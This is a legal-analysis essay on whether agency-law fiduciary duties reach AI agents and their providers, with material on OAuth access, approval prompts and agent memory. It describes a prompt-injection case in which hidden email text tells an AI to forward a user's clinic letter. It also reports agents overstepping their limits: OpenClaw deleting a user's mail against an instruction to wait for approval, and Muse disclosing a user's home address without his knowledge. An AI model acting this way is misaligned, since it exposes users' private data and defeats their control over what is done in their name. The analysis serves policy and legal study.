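# Do the fiduciary duties of human personal assistants carry over to AI agents?

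## What is a fiduciary duty, and how does an AI agent get into a user's email and phone?

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put another person's interests before one's own within a relationship of trust. Trustees owe it to the beneficiaries of a trust, lawyers to their clients, and directors to their companies. In US law, a personal assistant who opens an employer's post, answers the phone and keeps the diary is also a fiduciary for that work, even if the contract doesn't mention loyalty.

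The duty comes from agency law, the rules about people who act for other people. The principal is the person who wants something done. The legal agent is the person or company that agrees to do it. The third party is whoever the legal agent deals with, such as the restaurant that takes the booking or the clinic that sends the letter. The standard US summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it but need not. The Restatement treats agency as a fiduciary relationship that arises when both sides agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. The agreement can be informal. An employer who hands over a mailbox password and an assistant who starts sorting the mail have probably made one.

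Agency lets one person change another's legal position. If an assistant with authority to sell the employer's old car accepts an offer, the employer has a contract with a buyer they may never have met. The assistant also learns private things on the job, like what the employer earns and which doctors write to them. A contract alone is a poor way to govern how the assistant uses this power and information, because no drafter could list every situation beforehand. It might cover filing bank statements and declining invitations, but not what to do when a letter arrives from an oncologist, a journalist calls, or a supplier offers the assistant a gift for moving an invoice to the top of the pile. The employer may never hear about most of these events, because they hired an assistant so they wouldn't have to watch the post themselves.

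So the law adds an open-ended standard requiring the fiduciary to act for the principal's benefit within the job. A court applies it afterwards, so neither side can know in advance exactly what it will require. In practice, though, it breaks down into narrower duties, chiefly loyalty, care and confidentiality.

Much the same problem arises when the helper is software. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that a user may never see the options an AI agent passed over or how it reached its choice, so disclosing a conflict of interest does little good. They are arguing for a new legal duty, and whether existing law already supplies one is a separate question.

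### How the access works

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes a goal from a user and acts on it with tools and accounts. A chatbot can help draft a reply to a colleague, while an AI agent can in theory receive the colleague's message, work out an answer and send it (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). The software industry shortens the term to "agent", which can be confusing here because the legal term implies duties that the industry's term does not.

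To do any of this, the software needs delegated access, meaning permission to read or act in the user's account or on their device. Brixi, a small software vendor, describes the usual way to grant this access to a Gmail account. The user flips a switch in the vendor's app, which opens a Google sign-in tab. The user then picks an account and may have to click past a warning that Google has not verified the app. A consent screen then lists the permissions the software requests, and Brixi advises customers to use "Select all".

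Once the user agrees, Google issues a token, a string of characters that the software presents with each request in place of the password. This process follows a standard called OAuth. Each token has a scope, which lists what the software may do, such as only read messages or both read and send them. Google enforces the scope on its own servers, so a request outside it fails. The user can withdraw permission by disconnecting the app.

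A scope limits what kinds of action an agent can take, but not why it takes them. Permission to read mail generally covers a letter from an oncologist as well as a pizza coupon, and permission to send mail doesn't limit the agent to sensible recipients. Mailboxes also receive password-reset links for other accounts, so access to a mailbox can give an agent a way into those accounts too. Veronica Rivera, who teaches at Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, compared using an AI agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list" in an interview for *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

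The provider runs a second check on top of the mail host's. OpenAI explains that in ChatGPT, the mail host's authorisation determines which account the software can use and what permissions it has, while a separate setting determines when the software asks the user before acting. OpenAI lists sending an email, deleting a file, making a purchase and sharing health information among the actions that may call for extra review. Google's servers would reject a request outside the AI agent's permissions even if the agent malfunctioned, but the "ask first" setting depends on the company that built the agent.

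Agents often connect to other tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the first version had no authorisation system of its own. Later revisions added one based on OAuth, but it is still optional, and developers have implemented it unevenly.

Some websites offer no such connection, and there the AI agent can log in much as a person would. Since December 2, 2026, OpenAI's personal AI agents, called dots, have been able to sign in to supported sites with the user's saved logins. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security site's reading of OpenAI's help pages, the user approves a login, and with the password manager 1Password the model never sees the password. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval covers many visits.

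Control of the screen gives an agent even more access. The software captures an image of the screen, the model picks the next tap or keystroke, the software carries it out, and the process repeats. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that Doubao, a voice assistant built into some smartphones in China, can complete tasks in any app on the phone once the user gives permission. This method has no equivalent of a scope, so unless the phone or the app blocks it, the software can open almost anything the user could, including text messages with login codes.

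Users do not always know which of these kinds of access they have granted. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported that Meta's AI agent, Muse, had monitored notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, although he had never granted that access. A Meta spokesperson replied that the feature is "entirely opt-in" and works only after the user has turned on two separate settings. Grantham-Philips reports both accounts, which conflict. In early October, Apple announced new controls for the Mac, citing AI agents that get into mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding, but it did not name any company.

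An AI agent also keeps notes about the user from one task to the next. These notes are a large part of its usefulness, but they remain after the user withdraws the permission that produced them. OpenAI tells users that disconnecting a Google app does not automatically delete existing chats or saved memories. Users have even less control over what dots remember. According to OpenAI's help pages, as quoted by Xcelcor, users currently cannot view, delete or directly change individual dot memories, though OpenAI does accept requests to delete personal information. Memory also combines facts that used to be in separate apps. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an AI agent with data from several areas of life could infer an illness, money trouble or immigration status that the user never disclosed to anyone.

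A human assistant also remembers things after leaving the job, but those memories are not stored on a company's servers.

### The AI agents on sale in late 2026

Meta launched its AI agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, suggests thinking of it as a computer on Meta's servers that can connect to and control the user's email, calendar or health information. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* lists Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify and Apple Health among the services Muse connects to. Muse can also build its own connections to other services that have a public programming interface.

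When Muse proposes an action, a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user to approve it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can allow reading without writing and can limit a permission to one task or a period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that they did not want a prompt for every small step, because people who see too many prompts start approving them by reflex. That seems right, but someone then has to decide in advance which steps are small enough not to need a prompt.

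In late September, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account. Grantham-Philips reports that Robb later traced the disclosure to an "always allow" permission he had granted during setup, but said he had expected Muse to check with him anyway.

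OpenAI introduced dots on September 29. A dot runs on the company's GPT-6 Astra model, has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (OpenAI, *dots のご紹介*, 2026, the Japanese version of the launch post). It also starts with what ChatGPT remembers about the user (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*). Voorhees tried one for a few days and found that at first it could access only its own machine (*OpenAI’s Dots*, 2026). It asked for other tools as tasks required them, and he could also let it use his Mac. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), so European and British law on personal data now matters for these products as well as American law.

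OpenClaw is free, open-source software, first released in November 2025. Users usually install it on their own machine and link it to a language model of their choice. It can access whatever that machine and the linked accounts can access. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe it as designed without safety or security guardrails. It still spread quickly in the United States and in China, where authorities later restricted its use in banks, government agencies and state-owned enterprises.

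### The companies in the chain

When a user in London connects a dot to Gmail and uses it from an iPhone, at least four roles are involved. The model developer trained the language model, and the provider offers the AI agent and writes the terms that the user accepts. OpenAI fills both of these roles here. Google is the mail host, which stores the messages and issues the token. Apple is the phone maker, and its operating system determines what one app can see of another. The user has separate terms with each company, and each company can limit the agent in a different way. Google can refuse a scope, Apple can close off part of the device, and OpenAI can make its software request permission first.

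Muse has the same arrangement, with Meta as both provider and model developer, because it runs on Meta's own Muse Spark model (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). OpenClaw may have no provider. The user who installs it takes on much of that role, and the model developer may know nothing about the mailbox except the text it receives for processing.

Connected apps can spread a user's data to more companies. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT uses an app, it may send the company behind that app relevant parts of the conversation and, if the user has memory switched on, relevant memories. A user's inbox also contains messages from other people, such as friends, relatives and patients, who haven't agreed to any of this.

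### Three cases

Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026) that he would love the help but does not trust current products with his email. He said they could "be taken advantage of" or go beyond what their users told them to do. Those are two of the three worries that matter for fiduciary law; the third is about the company behind the software. In each case below, the user has given an AI agent permission to read, send and delete mail.

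A stranger sends the user an email with a line hidden below the visible text, in white letters on a white background. The line instructs any AI reading the email to forward the latest letter from the user's clinic to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the AI agent follows the hidden instruction and sends the letter. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. OpenAI concedes, in a passage that Xcelcor quotes, that its defences reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". The human equivalent is an assistant who reads out a diagnosis to a caller claiming to be from the insurance company.

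In the hypothetical case of the *mined inbox*, the AI agent does everything the user asks, but the provider uses what it finds in the inbox to choose advertisements or train its next model. A human assistant would be doing something similar by copying the employer's letters for a marketing firm and keeping the fee. Meta says that it does not pass Muse conversations to its advertising systems, though Engadget adds that shopping through Muse could "indirectly" influence the ads people see.

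Suppose a user tells an AI agent to go through an overfull inbox, suggest what to delete and wait for approval. The agent immediately deletes several hundred messages and forwards a few others to people who should not have them. It is like an office temp who is asked to mark files for shredding and shreds them instead. No outsider has interfered, and no company gains anything. A version of this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, who had given OpenClaw the same kind of instruction. Axios reported that it deleted files from her Mac, but Genasci Smith and colleagues, who link to her own post, say it deleted emails from her inbox.

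## What does a human personal assistant owe the person they work for?

When an assistant leaks a letter or pockets a commission, what the employer can recover depends on which duty the assistant broke. Deborah DeMott, a Duke law professor who was the Restatement's Reporter (lead drafter), divides a legal agent's duties into two groups in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*. Duties of loyalty concern whose interests the assistant serves, and duties of performance concern how well the assistant does the work and within what limits.

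### Loyalty, secret profits and confidentiality

Under the general rule in §8.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a legal agent must act "loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the job. For example, an assistant booking a hotel should pick the one that suits the employer, even if the assistant's cousin manages another. The rule applies even to assistants who have no discretion and handle no property, so it covers someone who only opens the mail.

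An assistant can also breach the duty of loyalty by doing nothing. The law generally treats a principal as knowing whatever their legal agent learns that matters to the job. Suppose an assistant reads a letter giving the employer thirty days to dispute a bill, then stops turning up and tells nobody. The employer may lose the right to dispute a bill they have never seen. DeMott regards such silent abandonment as a breach of loyalty and not just poor work.

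Under §8.02 of the Restatement, an assistant may not use the job to get a material benefit from an outsider. The Restatement's illustration is a jockey who agrees to ride a horse for $500. A gambler with a large bet on the horse promises the jockey $5,000 if it wins, and neither of them tells the owner. The jockey has breached the duty even though the horse won. *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) explains that the side payment may affect how the jockey interprets the owner's instructions. The owner might have wanted to save the horse's strength for later races. A travel agency that pays an assistant $50 per booking creates the same problem, even if every fare is the cheapest available.

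Two related rules forbid an assistant to compete with the employer (§8.04) or to deal with the employer as an adverse party (§8.03), for example by secretly buying the employer's old car through a friend. Common practice in the trade is no excuse if the employer didn't know about it.

The duty of confidentiality is in §8.05, next to a similar rule about property. An assistant may not use the employer's property, or use or communicate their confidential information, "for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party". Selling an actor's travel dates to a photographer is a clear breach. The older Restatement also covered information outside the assigned task, including papers that the legal agent had examined in secret, according to Lumen Learning, a publisher of open textbooks. Courts allow some leeway over property. *Relationships of Trust and Confidence in the Workplace* (DeMott, 2015)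 cites a Delaware judge who warned against reading the rule in a "nonsensical, Stalinist way" that would punish employees for harmless personal use of an office computer.

An employer can consent to any of this, provided the assistant has been open about the facts that matter.

### Care, authority, candour and accounts

Under §8.08, an assistant must be as careful, competent and diligent as assistants in similar circumstances normally are. Special skill raises the standard, and so does claiming to have it. An assistant who advertises twenty years' experience of running private offices must meet the standard of someone with that experience.

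Under §8.09, an assistant must stay within the authority the employer has given and obey lawful instructions. Authority covers what the employer asked for and the steps needed to do it, as a reasonable person in the assistant's position would understand them. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, a shop owner asks an administrative assistant for a cup of coffee, and the assistant charges a $12,000 espresso machine to the owner's account. The assistant probably had no authority to buy it.

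Real cases are less clear-cut. Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for years, always after discussing them with her. When she entered a nursing home in Omaha, he signed the admission papers in an office while she waited in her room. One of them was an optional agreement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court. A Nebraska court held on appeal that he had authority to sign the papers the home required for admission, but not to give up his mother's right to a jury trial.

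An employer can also change the instructions at any time. The new instructions bind the assistant even if the employer had promised in a contract not to interfere, although the employer may be liable for breaking that promise.

Section 8.11 requires an assistant to make a reasonable effort to tell the employer facts that matter to the job, unless the employer has asked not to hear them or the assistant owes someone else a superior duty to keep quiet. These facts include the assistant's own mistakes. DeMott adapts an example from the philosopher Collin O'Neil, in which Bob spills coffee on Sue's laptop and dips her cat's paws in cold coffee so that she will blame the cat. In DeMott's version, Sue is a successful author and Bob is her assistant. Bob doesn't tell a lie, but Sue is entitled to expect that he won't trick her.

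Admitting a mistake may not be enough either, if the assistant leaves out some of the person's options. In *Merrill Lynch v. Cheng* (1990), a stockbroker bought more stock options than the customer had ordered, and they fell in value. He admitted this and told the customer to either sell them or send more money. A federal appeals court held that he should also have told the customer about the right to refuse the unauthorised purchases.

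Finally, §8.12 requires an assistant to keep the employer's money and belongings separate from anyone else's, and to account for what comes in and goes out. For most assistants, this means keeping receipts for the household card. Some statutes require more of people who hold a formal power of attorney. In Florida, they must record every transaction and take an inventory each time they open the principal's safe-deposit box.

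### Is a careless leak a breach of confidentiality?

The wording of §8.05 probably doesn't cover accidental disclosure, because it concerns information that the assistant uses or communicates for their own purposes or an outsider's. An assistant who leaves bank statements on a train has no purpose in doing so, and one who emails a medical letter to the wrong Dr Patel is trying to help the employer. In both cases the natural claim is for lack of care under §8.08. If the second assistant had ignored an instruction never to email anything from the clinic, the employer could also rely on §8.09.

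Short summaries of the law tend to leave out the purpose for which information is used or disclosed. Open Casebook, for example, describes a duty not to "disclose or misuse" confidential information. Lumen Learning says the older rule also barred using information in ways that would injure the principal. An employer's lawyer could cite that broader language, but it still requires a use, and losing a folder on a train is hard to describe as using the information in it.

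It matters in practice whether a breach is classed as one of care or of loyalty. To win a claim for breach of the duty of care, the employer has to show that the assistant did worse than a normal assistant would have done, and there is usually no profit to recover. A contract can also lower the standard of care fairly easily, while consent to disloyalty has to be specific and informed.

### What the employer can recover

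An assistant who breaches a duty may have to pay for the resulting loss. If the breach was disloyal, it can be easier to prove that it caused the loss. DeMott cites decisions in which the employer only had to prove that the disloyalty was a substantial factor in the loss, and did not have to prove that the loss would have been avoided without it. New Jersey's Supreme Court used stricter language in *Cameco, Inc. v. Gedicke* (1999), holding that an employer seeking damages must show that the breach proximately caused them.

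An assistant sued for carelessness might invoke the economic loss rule, which often confines claims for purely financial harm to contract law. DeMott points out that the rule does not block a claim when the duty comes from the agency relationship and not only from the contract. But the employer must still show a loss, which may be difficult if a leaked diagnosis has caused only embarrassment.

Disloyal assistants must also hand over what they gained, even if the employer lost nothing. DeMott compares two investment managers. One secretly borrows from the client's account and returns the money with interest, and the other never touches it. The borrowing leaves the client no poorer, but the client would still choose the honest manager, because the other took a risk with the client's money without asking. If disloyalty were penalized only when it caused provable harm, people would be tempted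 to risk it. A court can also cancel a transaction that resulted from the breach and, in serious cases, award punitive damages.

The harshest remedy is loss of pay. In *Phansalkar v. Andersen Weinroth* (2003), a banker secretly accepted stock options and other investment opportunities from three of his employer's clients. He acted loyally on a fourth deal, and argued that his work had made money for the bank overall. The federal appeals court in New York held that he could still forfeit everything the bank had paid him over a year and a half, on top of the secret profits. By contrast, in a 2000 Illinois case, a bank employee who had pleaded guilty to fraud lost only $22,360 in bonuses out of about half a million dollars in pay and benefits over nine years. Some courts order forfeiture only if the disloyalty did more harm than the work did good. DeMott prefers the strict approach but accepts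 that judges should keep some discretion over the amount, which matters a lot for a personal assistant on a modest salary.

The New Jersey court also confirmed that disloyalty can lead to equitable relief, including injunctions. An injunction is often the most valuable remedy for protecting private information, because it can stop an assistant from publishing letters, while damages can't make them private again after publication.

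These remedies remain available after the assistant has left. The ban on competing ends with the job, but the duty of confidentiality in §8.05 has no end date. An assistant who resigns in March can work for a rival in April, but can't sell the story of the old employer's divorce even ten years later if it is still confidential.

### Do junior employees owe all of this?

The duties above come from the Restatement of Agency, which treats every employee as a legal agent and therefore as a fiduciary. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls it the most authoritative text on agency. But US courts disagree about whether it is right on this point, and another summary of the law from the institute that publishes it contradicts it.

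The 2015 Restatement of Employment Law limits the full duty of loyalty to employees in a position of trust and confidence. These are mainly managers, professionals and other skilled staff who use substantial discretion without close supervision. Other employees may owe a weaker duty of loyalty implied in their contracts, or a limited fiduciary duty covering any trade secrets they learn.

Courts disagree about whether every employee owes the employer a duty of loyalty. DeMott cites *Synthes v. Emerge Medical* (2014), in which a federal court applying Pennsylvania law held that an employee owes loyalty as the employer's legal agent. She contrasts it with *TalentBurst v. Collabera* (2008), where a court applying Massachusetts law held that a rank-and-file employee does not, unless special circumstances point to a relationship of trust. In Delaware, even a non-essential employee may be a fiduciary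 and have to disclose certain conflicts, according to *Court of Chancery Delineates Employee Duties in Case of First Impression*, a note by the law firm Morris James on a 2009 decision. Axley's *Do Some Employees Have Fiduciary Duties, Too?* explains that Wisconsin courts ask whether someone is a "key employee", which depends on the person's actual responsibilities and the harm they could do by misusing them.

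In *Cameco*, the New Jersey court took a middle position. Donald Gedicke earned about $38,000 a year arranging deliveries for a food company. He and his wife also ran a transport business that served two of the company's competitors, and he spent up to fifteen minutes of each working day on it. The court held that helping a competitor could breach his duty of loyalty, and sent the case back for trial. It added that people in positions of trust owe a higher duty than those who do low-level tasks, and that many families need a second income.

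A good reason to limit the duty is that an employer facing a claim for wrongful dismissal may respond by accusing the worker of disloyalty, and the threat alone could deter workers with good cases. Many employees also never deal with outsiders on the employer's behalf, so agency law fits their work poorly. But if junior staff aren't fiduciaries by default, employers are likely to have them sign forms declaring that they are. DeMott expects many of those forms to end up in a personnel file without the employee having paid them much attention.

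Personal assistants are far from the easiest employees to exempt from fiduciary duties. DeMott argues that Sue has to trust her assistant, Bob, even if she checks his work constantly, because he learns about her travel, her finances and her dealings with publishers. DeMott makes the same point about law-firm staff who only enter data or review documents. Access to the employer's mail seems to matter much more here than pay or job title. A court that looks for a relationship of trust and confidence should usually find one when an assistant reads all of an employer's mail and answers it in their name, although it might not find one when a part-time helper files sealed envelopes.

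The employment Restatement leaves a more serious gap in confidentiality, one that the agency Restatement doesn't have. Its loyalty rule protects trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret. Other confidential information is protected only by contract. The plans for a new product would qualify as a trade secret, but a letter from an oncologist generally wouldn't. DeMott raises the same problem with patients' names and histories in hospital records. So if a court followed the employment Restatement closely, an assistant could be a fiduciary and still have no duty, apart from a contract, to keep most of a private mailbox confidential.

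It is also unclear whether the duty depends on what the assistant believed. In a 2014 case in Washington, D.C., an unpaid intern secretly removed documents and recorded conversations at a Muslim civil rights group for a documentary. The group had given him a confidentiality agreement, but he never returned it. The court held that the issue was whether he believed he owed a duty of confidentiality, and left that question for trial. DeMott thinks this is the wrong test, since a person who deliberately wins others' trust by posing as a loyal intern should owe the duties of one. That seems right, because otherwise insincere assistants would owe less than sincere ones.

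In English law, all employees owe a duty of fidelity, but the usual view is that only those with specific powers and responsibilities also owe fiduciary duties, though the two are hard to tell apart (Felicia Epstein, *All in good faith*). Lewis Silkin's *Fiduciary duties beyond the boardroom* (2026) describes a recent dispute over staff who prepared to compete with their employer. The court held that the duty of fidelity alone barred them from secretly acting against the employer or misusing its confidential information. Fiduciary duties could also arise where an employer had trusted an employee with information or opportunities.

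English employers can't assume that a court will find those extra duties. A helmet maker lost at trial and on appeal when it sued a salesman who had developed his own design and taken it to a rival (Pinsent Masons' *Hat spat centres on fiduciary stooshie*). An ordinary English employee may also be freer to keep quiet about their own wrongdoing. In *Bell v. Lever Brothers* (1932), two of the Lords said employees had no "superadded duty to confess". The Court of Appeal did require a confession in 2004, but from a company's sales and marketing director rather than an ordinary employee such as a personal assistant.

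### When a firm supplies the assistant

Some people get their assistant through a concierge firm, which agrees to run their diary and correspondence and assigns the work to one of its staff. The firm is then the client's legal agent, and the assistant is a subagent, someone the legal agent appoints to do work it has agreed to do for the principal. Under §3.15, the subagent owes duties to both the firm and the client, and the firm is responsible to the client for what the subagent does.

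An assistant can owe a client a duty of confidentiality without having signed anything with them. DeMott discusses *Veleron v. Morgan Stanley* (2015), in which a borrower accused Morgan Stanley of trading on confidential information about the borrower's loan. The bank had been working for the lender and had no confidentiality agreement. The court called that a "woeful omission" but held that it didn't matter, because the bank could owe confidentiality as the lender's subagent.

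The subagent rule fills a gap in ordinary employer liability. Under §7.07, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their employment, but not for an independent course of conduct that the employee never meant to serve the employer. A concierge who sells a client's letters for private gain could fall outside §7.07, leaving the client to sue a concierge with no money. The subagent rule makes the firm liable anyway, because the firm promised the client loyal service and chose who would provide it. DeMott adds that any forfeiture should come out of the firm's fee, since the client paid the firm. But the client's agreement with the firm can change this allocation.

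If a staffing agency only finds a temp and never agreed to handle the client's correspondence, and the client tells the temp what to do each day, the temp is probably the client's own legal agent, not the agency's subagent. The agency might still be liable for careless vetting. In Britain, a temp may not owe the client a duty of fidelity. According to *Trust, confidence and fidelity*, guidance from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, the duty exists between employers and employees, and an agency worker is unlikely to be an employee. A British client would do well to get a written confidentiality agreement.

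### The three cases with a human assistant

The first assistant reads out a diagnosis to a caller pretending to be from the insurance company. The assistant meant to help the employer, so this is probably not a breach of loyalty or of §8.05. But if a normally careful assistant would have hung up and called the insurer back on a known number, the assistant is liable for the loss that the employer can prove. If the caller was very convincing and the employer had given no instructions about medical calls, the assistant may owe nothing. Either way, an assistant who realises what has happened has to tell the employer promptly. The caller is a wrongdoer too. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), claims against people who induce someone else's employee to reveal business secrets date back to Roman law, but a diagnosis isn't a business secret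 and the caller may be impossible to find.

In the human version of the mined inbox, the assistant copies the employer's letters for a marketing firm and keeps the fee. Using confidential information for their own purposes and the marketing firm's breaches §8.05, and taking the secret fee breaches §8.02. Both are breaches even if the employer suffered no harm or liked the resulting offers. The employer can claim the fee, seek an injunction against further copying and ask the court to take back some of the assistant's pay. If a concierge firm had supplied the assistant, the client could pursue that firm as well.

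A temp who shreds files after being told only to mark them has breached §8.09. The instruction "Wait for my approval" leaves little room for a reasonable misunderstanding. A legal agent who exceeds their authority must cover the resulting loss, except for any loss the employer could have avoided, so an employer with copies in another cabinet can't claim as if the files were permanently lost. Posting a few files to the wrong people would also be a failure of care and obedience, unless the temp was serving their own interests or someone else's. The temp must tell the employer quickly, while there is still a chance of getting the papers back.

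## Is an AI agent, or the company behind it, the user's agent in law?

The temp owes the employer these duties because the temp is a legal agent. When an AI agent does the same work, the software itself is fairly clearly not a legal agent under US law. The company that provides it might be, but that question is open, and the answer probably varies by product.

### Can software be a legal agent?

Under §1.04 of the Restatement, only a "person" can be a principal or a legal agent. The word covers individuals, organizations, governments and anything else with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. The law gives companies that capacity but hasn't given it to language models, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that rule it out. According to a comment on the section, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and at present programs are "instrumentalities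 of the persons who use them".

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point to a more basic obstacle. A legal agent agrees to work under the principal's control, and software doesn't agree to anything. Muse may reply "I'll take care of it", but that doesn't obligate it to do so. The usual penalties don't work either. In one of their examples, a principal allows up to $100 for an overnight delivery and the legal agent spends $150. If that was beyond the legal agent's authority, the legal agent owes the extra $50. An AI agent has no money of its own to repay it.

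The Restatement's position has critics. Kolt notes that its words "at present" leave room for a different rule later, and that it cites only one supporting article and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. One of them, John Fischer, argued in 1997 that if a principal uses a computer as it would a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer later added that agency law already expects legal agents to use discretion, and sometimes to act directly against their instructions. OpenClaw likewise used its own discretion and acted against Summer Yue's instructions.

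On the other side, Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that bots do what their programmers tell them, without judgment. DeMott, who drafted the Restatement, compared such programs in 2006 to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt considers these descriptions out of date because current systems can deceive their users and withhold information from them. He is right about the technology, but this doesn't settle the legal question, because a sheepdog also uses judgment and sometimes disobeys without being the farmer's legal agent.

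Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law would stop being useful just when the software became hardest to control. A principal generally isn't liable for acts outside a legal agent's actual or apparent authority. So if an AI agent did something nobody had authorised or expected, responsibility would fall on the software, and an injured person would have nobody to collect damages from.

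Legislators could change this by making software a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of making the most autonomous robots "electronic persons", but by 2020 it opposed giving AI systems legal personality. Wyoming lets people register companies managed by algorithms, but the legal person is the company, not the program. Making software a legal person without giving it assets would also achieve little except to let the provider blame the software. If lawmakers gave the software assets and its developers trained it to protect them, the software would have interests of its own that could conflict with the user's, a problem Kolt takes from the philosopher Matthew Oliver. Agency law exists largely to control such conflicts.

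The software can't be the provider's subagent either, though a concierge firm's employee can be the firm's. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a 2025 draft paper by the legal scholar Inyoung Cheong and colleagues, gives two reasons. A subagent is personally liable to the principal (here, the user), but an AI agent can't pay damages. A subagent must also put the principal's interests ahead of those of the firm that appointed it, but developers generally design AI agents to follow the provider's instructions when they conflict with the user's.

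### Who answers for what the software does?

If the software is only a tool, US law usually binds its user to the contracts it makes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has enacted, calls programs that act without a human reviewing each step "electronic agents", although the drafters' comments explain that such a program is the tool of the person using it. Under the Act, two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

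Matt Robb's keyboard sale took place in Toronto, but if he had lived in Ohio, the buyer could have argued that the two had a contract. Robb had given Muse a job and an "always allow" permission, and it wouldn't necessarily matter that he knew nothing about the deal. The model law can excuse an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program, but it doesn't clearly help a person whose own AI agent makes the error.

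A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach when Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount (Desai and Riedl 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, but the tribunal held it liable for what the chatbot said. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but few of them are likely to excuse a business because its software made the promise.

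Treating an AI agent as a tool is bad for a private individual, who may be bound by its deals much as an employer is bound by an assistant's, but has no assistant to sue for disloyalty or carelessness. The shop owner whose assistant ordered a $12,000 espresso machine can also argue that the assistant had no authority to buy it. A user would find it harder to argue that an AI agent exceeded its authority, because a tool is never given authority in the first place.

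But these statutes deal with contracts between the user and outsiders, not with what the provider owes the user. They don't prevent the provider from being the user's legal agent. If a concierge firm uses software to book a client's hotel, the booking can bind the client while the firm still owes the client loyalty and care.

### Does the provider meet the test?

Meta and OpenAI are companies, so either could be a legal agent. Under §1.01 of the Restatement, the user must indicate agreement that the provider will act on the user's behalf and under the user's control, and the provider must agree to do so. What the parties call the relationship isn't decisive, so selling something called an "agent" doesn't make a provider a legal agent, and a provider may still be one even if its terms deny it. Courts have long had to look past the label. Kolt quotes an English judge, Lord Herschell, who complained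 in 1897 that "no word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'".

Suppose a user connects a dot to Gmail, tells it to answer routine mail and asks it to book a dentist's appointment.

The user's assent is probably the easiest part to establish. The user has given access to a mailbox and instructions about what to do with it, and a human assistant given the same would reasonably think they had the job. OpenAI could reply that the user only meant to use some software, as with a spam filter. That argument works for spam filters because they don't write to anyone, but it is weaker when the software writes to a dentist in the user's name.

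The next part is whether the provider acts on the user's behalf. Plenty of businesses do useful things for their customers without representing them, and a comment on §3.14 of the Restatement warns that it can be hard to tell which kind of business one is dealing with. *Agents Aren't Agents* compares several situations:

- A user asks ChatGPT to find the cheapest flights. This isn't agency, because ChatGPT takes no action that affects anyone else.
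- A user tells an airline's own AI agent to book a seat. The user is at most a third party here, dealing with the airline's representative.
- A user has Cursor, an AI coding tool, update the user's blog. The draft sees no agency here either, because Cursor works under the user's name and not its own.
- An author signs up with LitAI, an imaginary literary agency whose AI agents pitch manuscripts to publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent.

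The reason given for the Cursor example is doubtful, because legal agents ordinarily act in the principal's name, as an assistant does when signing letters in the employer's name. A better reason is that Cursor only changes the user's own web page. A dot that books a dentist appointment deals with an outsider and may commit the user to a cancellation fee, so on this point it is closer to LitAI.

Control is harder to establish. The user chooses the task, can change it halfway through and can withdraw the software's access. But Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in the newer version of *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the control agency law requires is split among too many parties. One company trains the model, another may host it, and a third may add standing instructions, tools and safety filters. The user can't see or change any of this and has no contract with most of these companies.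 A stranger can also influence the software through prompt injection. Cheong and colleagues conclude that none of the companies fits the role of legal agent.

The argument that users have too little control for a legal agency relationship is serious, but it is weaker than it seems. Clients of a concierge firm don't control how the firm trains its staff or what it forbids them to do, but they control the errand, and that is usually enough control for agency. The Restatement accepts that a principal's control is incomplete, because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". A provider also doesn't take control away from the user by making its software refuse illegal requests, since a human legal agent has no duty to obey unlawful instructions. Human assistants also remain legal agents after con artists manipulate them.

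The number of companies involved also depends on the product. OpenAI is both model developer and provider for dots, as Meta is for Muse, so each could be a single legal agent that buys some services from others. The earlier draft came close to this view when it called the provider the "only plausible" legal agent in the LitAI example, but the newer version is more pessimistic. I think the earlier view fits Muse and dots better, while the newer one fits products a small company has assembled from other companies' models and tools.

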